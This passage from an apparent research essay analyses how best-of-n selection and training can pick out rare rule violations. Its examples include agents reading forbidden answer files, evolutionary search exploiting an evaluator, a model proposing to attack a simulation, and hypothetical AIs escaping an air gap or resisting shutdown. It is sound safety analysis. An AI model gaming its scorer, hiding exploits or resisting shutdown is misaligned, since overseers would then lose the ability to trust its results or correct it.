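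Communication helps less when agents can't tell which result is better. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents had no reliable score while they worked, Park and colleagues found that a team of two did no better than two independent attempts. Progress can also stall. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), a team that continued for another 30 proposals per agent improved by only 1.4%. When legitimate progress has nearly stopped, an exploit that adds even a small gain can produce the highest score.

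Neither Park and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured whether teams spread exploits, but the way the teams work makes it plausible. Park and colleagues told agents to adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and an exploit that raises the measured score meets that condition. Agents also combined partial discoveries, so one might find an unprotected file and another might work out how to use it, even if neither would have completed the exploit alone.

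Sharing also removes a useful comparison. If one of 100 independent agents cheats, the designer still has 99 honest results, and an unusually high score stands out. If teammates copy the exploit, a whole team of ten may report similar scores, which the designer could mistake for confirmation. Separate teams limit the spread, but a team using the exploit can still win when the system picks the highest-scoring team. The shared log does give a reviewer a written record of where a method came from, and another agent may report that the method breaks the rules.

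Park and colleagues reduced the opportunities for cheating in two of their tasks by running the evaluation outside the agents' environment and returning only feedback such as a score. This prevented any agent from obtaining the test answers and sharing them with its team.

### The missing measurement

These reports seldom give the base rate, the number of candidates and the final choice for the same system. Roth and colleagues measured how often agents opened the forbidden files, but ran each model only once per task and set of instructions, and no scorer chose among the runs. Georgiev and colleagues observed exploits that won, but didn't report how many proposals contained them or how often a smaller search would have avoided them. Park and colleagues and Wang and colleagues varied the number of agents but didn't count violations.

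Published cases also overrepresent exploits that are easy to notice, such as those that produce impossible scores. An exploit that produces a believable improvement may never be reported.

A direct test would be to run one agent 100 times on each of Roth and colleagues' 89 tasks, select the run with the best visible score from batches of different sizes, and check whether that run had opened the folder. Roth and colleagues spent about $2,500 on 2,225 runs. At the same cost per run, the 8,900 runs for one model would cost about $10,000.

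## Arguments over whether the search or the policy is the source of danger

Nobody has yet measured how often selection picks a real agent's rare violation as the result a company uses, so researchers argue partly from how these systems work. Some blame the search, because an extensive enough search will find any gap in a restriction, while others blame the policy, because selection can only choose among the policy's proposals. The answer affects whether designers should draw fewer candidates, repair the scorer or train a better policy.

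### Searches that designers hope will fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that designers should never run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them and rely on it finding none. *Non-adversarial principle*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains why with the example of designers who keep an advanced AI off the internet by disconnecting its hardware. If the AI searches for a way online, the designers are safe only if it finds none, so they must have blocked every route, including those they never thought of. The AI might, for example, send phone signals through the pattern of its memory use, or persuade an operator to connect it.

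Yudkowsky doesn't object to barriers as a backup, just as nuclear power plants have concrete containment buildings even though nobody plans for the core to melt. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three approaches. *Directing* an AI means giving it goals that make its searches harmless, as with a postage model that has no tendency to read answer files. *Limiting* it means keeping it from searching in areas where designers don't trust its goals, as with AlphaZero, whose search tree contains no illegal moves. *Opposing* it means letting it search and trying to make the harmful attempts fail, as with a filter that rejects finished programs.

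The principle is hard to follow because a useful search can lead to an unwanted one. A machine that cannot be switched off is better at fetching coffee, so a capable enough search for ways to fetch coffee will also find ways to avoid being switched off. If designers reward the machine for having an off switch, it still has a reason to stop people from pressing the switch. If they reward it for shutting down when someone presses the switch, it may first build another machine to fetch the coffee. Arbital calls putting the principle into practice a major open problem.

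### A search with no opponent in it

Nothing in the postage company's system represents the rule against reading the answer file. The model writes programs and the test suite counts how many tests they pass, so no part of the system is literally looking for a way to break it.

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* argues that a search can find a scorer's errors even without a hostile aim. In its example, someone chooses among ten actions by their estimated value. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have errors of about $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have errors of about $100. If the errors follow bell curves, the action with the highest estimate is one of the losing ones about 90% of the time.

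Sampling and scoring can therefore produce the same result as an adversarial search, but fixing a flaw affects the two differently. Suppose there are 100 equally likely ways to copy the answers, with a total base rate of one in 10,000, and a sample that copies always gets the top score. With 1,000 draws, the company uses a copied answer 9.5% of the time. If it blocks 90 of the 100 ways, this falls to 1%. A proposer that was trying to copy the answers would switch to one of the ten remaining ways, so the same fix might achieve almost nothing. For example, when Wang, Gleave and colleagues stopped the first attack on KataGo, they trained a new adversary, which learned the ring attack.

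Evolutionary search can also concentrate on a flaw in its evaluator that no part of the search represents. In the triangle problem, Georgiev and colleagues prompted AlphaEvolve's language model only for lists of numbers, but the search built later generations from lists that exploited the evaluator. In the puzzle with three guards, the model's written reasoning included a proposal to attack the simulation. Yudkowsky's principle clearly covers the guard puzzle, but it covers the triangle problem only if every search against an imperfect score counts as adversarial. That reading would also rule out AlphaGo, whose value network made mistakes.

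A barrier that held under any amount of search would count against the principle. The Lean proof checker is one, since it accepts only valid proofs, even from 10,000 attempts. The repaired score in the triangle problem is another, because it can never fall below the true minimum. In both cases, designers had mathematical grounds for relying on a search to find no way to cheat, but they had none on Terminal Bench, where repairs did little to stop known exploits. The principle is most convincing for tasks like Terminal Bench, where nobody can list all the ways to cheat.

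*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* is more optimistic about errors that arise without an adversary, which it treats as well-defined problems. It advises designers to limit how far they optimize a fixed measure and to check results independently before moving far beyond familiar conditions. This advice suits best-of-n sampling from a policy that has no information about the scorer. If the proposer is trying to pass the scorer's check, a separate check helps only if the proposer can't exploit it too.

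### Proposers that want high grades

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, criticizes designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. Suppose designers want diamonds, and build an actor whose only goal is a high rating from a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce. If some plan would make the grader return an absurdly high number without producing any diamonds, the actor prefers it to a plan that would produce them. Turner calls this *grader optimization*, and expects it to fail with any grader people are likely to build, because a capable actor can choose from so many plans.

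Turner compares a child who wants to work hard at school with one who wants to do whatever their mother would rate as hard work. They behave alike at first, but as the second child learns more about the mother, that child finds ways to impress her without working.

Turner's argument concerns the actor's goal when it plans, so he doesn't object to using ratings in training if the result is an agent whose goal is diamonds. The argument doesn't apply directly to ordinary best-of-n sampling. The postage company's model, for example, writes its 100 programs without access to their scores, and would write the same programs if the company had no test suite.

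According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from the research organization FAR AI, a system is more likely to exploit a model that helps to supervise it if developers train the system on the helper's output, or if the system has *situational awareness*, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. The risk is lower if the system's training depends little on the helper's output, as when the helper only inspects the system for hidden goals.

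Training against a scorer can make exploits common even if the policy has no representation of the scorer, because training reinforces any behavior that scores well. Luo and colleagues' real robot opened the wrong drawer almost three times as often after training with a flawed critic. A proposer that actively searches for the scorer's errors can also find ones that ordinary sampling would miss. Kwa and colleagues' optimization algorithm found texts with very high reward-model scores that Llama 2 would practically never have produced, however many samples were drawn.

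These results support the distinction between sampling from a policy and searching for a scorer's errors, but they don't show that today's agents want high grades above all. In Roth and colleagues' tests, three models never opened the folder of solutions after an explicit ban, even though it would have helped them pass. An agent that cared only about passing would have had reason to look, unless it expected to be caught. Yet when a task's tests contradicted its description, the models cheated in most runs.

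Turner's prediction would be wrong if a strong actor tried to fool a grader and failed. This happened in a narrow setting, where the repaired version of KernelBench stopped every attack by Claude Opus 4.7. But there are far fewer ways to fool a grader with code for graphics chips than with plans carried out in the real world.

### Is an agent with its own values safer?

Turner would rather build an agent that wants diamonds than one that wants high ratings. Critics reply that designers could easily give it slightly wrong values. A mother who tries to teach her child to value hard work might produce a child who values difficult challenges, enrolls in ever harder courses and gets worse grades. Similarly, trainers who mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones might reward an AI for the pictures. A capable agent that learned to value pictures would then look for the best way to get them, and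 its plans would look like exploits to the designers.

Turner answers that an agent that wants diamonds has a reason to avoid fooling itself, because a plan that only seems to produce diamonds won't get it any, whereas an actor that wants high ratings has a reason to look for such plans. Turner also argues that a small flaw in an agent's values needn't ruin everything it does.

The critics say graders don't have to be perfect either, because a grader needs to withstand only the errors that its particular actor can find. They also point out that an agent trying to make diamonds more efficiently may have to decide how many impurities a diamond can contain. If a more efficient process gives a slightly less pure product, the agent has a reason to explore borderline cases of its own idea of a diamond.

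Turner's answer works for mistakes that the agent would recognize as mistakes. It doesn't help where the agent's idea of a diamond differs from the designers', because the agent then has no reason to think anything is wrong.

### A few plausible plans

A learned policy may reduce the danger of search because it proposes only a few sensible plans. Turner observes that people often consider at most three plans before they act, and choosing among three gives much less opportunity to select a large error than searching through every possible plan.

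*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) explains why search and learned policies might differ in safety. A *direct optimizer*, such as Monte Carlo tree search, searches for the best answer to each new problem. An *amortized optimizer*, such as a trained neural network, learns from many solved problems and then answers new ones quickly. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds whatever scores highest, which may be nothing like its earlier behavior. An amortized optimizer only gets better at matching the solutions it learned from. If those solutions are safe, more computing power should make it safer, and the main danger is that it generalizes badly to unfamiliar problems. Millidge classes AlphaGo as a hybrid and expects advanced AI to be one too, relying mostly on the learned part.

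Best-of-n sampling can make an output at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample from the policy. A system that considers only three programs can therefore make a violation at most three times as likely, which supports the idea that the policy restrains the search.

Critics of Turner's argument reply that considering only two or three plans doesn't by itself make a system safe, because its safety then depends on how it generated those plans. In the idealized example of training a policy on its own best-of-16 winners, three rounds raised a proposal's base rate from 0.01% to 34%. A batch of three candidates from the resulting policy would contain that proposal 71% of the time, because three rounds of selection have already shaped the policy.

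Frequent violations with very few candidates would be evidence against the view that the policy restrains them. Without a warning, Roth and colleagues' agents often opened the folder in a single run, although an explicit ban stopped three of the five models. A policy can therefore strongly restrain violations that its instructions name but only weakly restrain others.

People are also an imperfect precedent. One critic notes that they fall for scams and join cults even though they consider few plans at a time. Turner attributes most such cases to other people who design ideas to win converts. The critic replies that many harmful ideologies come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions, and that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does.

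Developers may also be unwilling to keep the number of candidates small because, critics warn, a system that searches more widely may outperform one that doesn't. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, for example, passed the tests for more than three times as many software bugs with 250 attempts as with one. Turner argues that searching all possible plans would be wasteful, because the system must also work to protect its grader from the plans it finds. That is a good reason to avoid an unlimited search, but a company can't use it to decide whether to stop at three attempts or 250.

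### Filtering and training at equal pressure

Developers can use a scorer to filter a policy's outputs, as in best-of-n sampling, or to train the policy. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they usually train the policy against a reward model. The comments on *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (Buck, 2022) include a long debate about whether training is more dangerous than filtering.

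The commenter davidad argues that filtering a language model's answers by human preference is safer than training the model on those preferences. People sometimes prefer a confident, well-argued mistake to "I don't know". In ordinary text, answers that look well reasoned also tend to be more coherent, and a language model reproduces that correlation. Filtering chooses among answers for which the correlation still holds, but training can make every answer look better without making it more coherent.

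Another commenter, Erik Jenner, illustrates this with two correlated quantities. Suppose the appearance and accuracy of answers follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5. The best-looking of 1,000 answers is then 3.2 standard deviations above average in appearance and 1.6 above average in accuracy. Training could instead raise the appearance of all answers by 3.2 standard deviations without changing their accuracy.

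Buck replies that a penalty on KL divergence can prevent this. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), up to a constant, where β sets the strength of the penalty. It scales the probabilities of equally good-looking answers by the same factor, so it keeps the link between appearance and accuracy. In Jenner's example, it raises appearance by 3.2 and accuracy by 1.6, with a KL divergence of 5.3 nats. Raising appearance by the same amount without raising accuracy would take 7.0 nats.

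Real training may not find that policy. Sam Marks, another commenter, describes a model that divides its effort between a skill for giving true and persuasive answers and a skill for giving answers that are only persuasive. If the second skill earns higher scores, training without a penalty puts all the effort into it, and truthfulness falls to zero. Filtering the original model's answers for persuasiveness instead would have raised truthfulness. Paul Christiano replies that, with a KL penalty, such a difference arises only if the model cannot produce the ideal mixture of answers. Marks doubts that the example explains the failures researchers see in practice.

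The two methods can also give very different results when a scoring error is very large. The commenter LawrenceC imagines a million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. If all are equally likely, best-of-100 returns the adversarial sentence about once in 10,000 times, and its ordinary picks have an average reward of about 99. Training with β = 1 also gives ordinary sentences an average reward of 99, but the ideal policy then produces the adversarial sentence almost every time. To keep that sentence below half of all outputs, β must exceed about 7,200, which leaves the average reward of ordinary sentences at only 50.1, barely above the initial 50.

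The difference disappears if the designer caps all rewards at 100. Training with β = 1 then makes the adversarial sentence about 100 times as likely, as best-of-100 does. In this example, filtering and training are equally safe at equal pressure only when the reward has a maximum.

Jenner also suggests that filtering may seem safer only because people rarely filter hard enough to match the ratings of a trained model. The argument for equal pressure would fail if the two methods reached the same proxy score but regularly differed in true quality. Gao and colleagues' results support the argument, since gold scores were fairly similar at equal proxy scores. But a designer who compared the methods at equal KL divergence would have concluded that filtering was stronger.

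The amount of optimization pressure matters, but for rare violations designers also need to know how much each method can multiply a violation's probability. Neither the average score nor the KL divergence measures this.

Buck also argues that if a technique gets more out of a model, developers can reach the same performance with a less capable one. Best-of-n can do this too. With eight attempts, Malach's model matched a much larger one. A weaker model is probably worse at planning ways to fool its scorer, but the extra attempts give it more chances to fool the scorer by accident.

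### How much designers know about the policy and the scorer

People who trust a learned policy and those who fear the search can agree on the n-fold limit, but they disagree about whether designers can keep the base rate low enough for that limit to be reassuring. Angell and colleagues estimated an extremely low rate of harmful answers to one harmful request, but found that rewording the request could make a harmful answer far more likely. An agent's situation changes with every action it takes, so a low rate at the start of a task may be a poor guide to the rate an hour later.

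A reliable scorer would make the base rate of violations less important, because violations would lose even if they appeared. Arbital concedes that nobody had worked out exactly when optimizing a proxy does harm, and gives a case where it doesn't: if a measurement and the quality designers want follow correlated bell curves, choosing the highest measurement is the best way to get high quality. Yano and colleagues and Kwa and colleagues have since worked out some of the conditions, which depend on how scoring errors behave among the highest scores. The disagreement is partly about which tasks people have in mind, since designers can sometimes prove that the highest scores are right in mathematics but usually can't for plans that affect people.

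One proposed remedy is to make an AI cautious when it is unsure what people want. Arbital objects that a wide search will then find cases where the AI is confident and wrong. The familiarity penalty tested by Yu, Wu and Block has a similar weakness, because it would not penalize a violation that looks ordinary.

### Policies that plan before they answer

The distinction between a policy that proposes and a search that optimizes is less clear if the policy also does some searching. Millidge thought that powerful search inside a neural network would be difficult because current language models perform a fixed number of steps for each word. But a model can write down intermediate results and use them later, so it could spread a search over many words.

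Hidden planning is hard to detect because researchers may find information about a future word in a model that doesn't use it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore distinguishes between information that researchers can read in a model's internal activity and information that affects its output. It also cites evidence that a chess-playing network learned to look ahead, so a game network may do some planning even before the search begins.

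Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter test for planning. A model must represent a future word internally, and that representation must both cause the model to produce the word and shape the words before it. They gave Qwen-3 models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" before it can correctly write "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time.

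Hanna and Ameisen then changed the models' internal activity. When they switched off features that represented words such as "accountant", the models were less likely to choose "an" correctly. When they made those features five times as strong in cases where a model had failed, its performance improved greatly. But this planning spans only one or two words. The larger models completed rhyming couplets successfully more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they seldom shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it. Earlier researchers had found that kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

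Other studies also suggest that hidden plans are mostly short or vague:

- In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), two models' internal activity predicted their next few outputs, but the predictions became much weaker for outputs further ahead.
- *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) concludes that models are unlikely to work out a whole chain of reasoning before they start writing it.
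- In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers used the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B to predict its next move in a navigation task. They were right 66% of the time, against 25% by chance, and found signs of rough plans beyond the next move. They didn't need to show that the model used this information in order to predict its moves.

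Most of these experiments used models much smaller than today's best, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size. Capable agents also plan in their written reasoning, as GLM-5.2 did when it got around the ban on reading files. A single sample from such a policy can contain a search through several options.

Suppose a model considers 50 approaches to the postage task, then writes the program that it predicts will pass the most tests. If each approach has a one in 1,000 chance of being a way to copy the answers, and the model always selects copying when it is available, a single program copies them 4.9% of the time. In a batch of 100 programs, there is a 99% chance that at least one does. The n-fold limit still holds, because 4.9% is the base rate for finished programs. But a designer who counts only the 100 candidates overlooks the 5,000 approaches that the model considered.

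A developer can test whether a policy is looking for exploits or producing them by accident. The developer closes one loophole, tells the policy about the change, and then measures how often it tries the others. Those rates should stay about the same if the exploits were accidents. If the rates rise, the policy is probably looking for another exploit.
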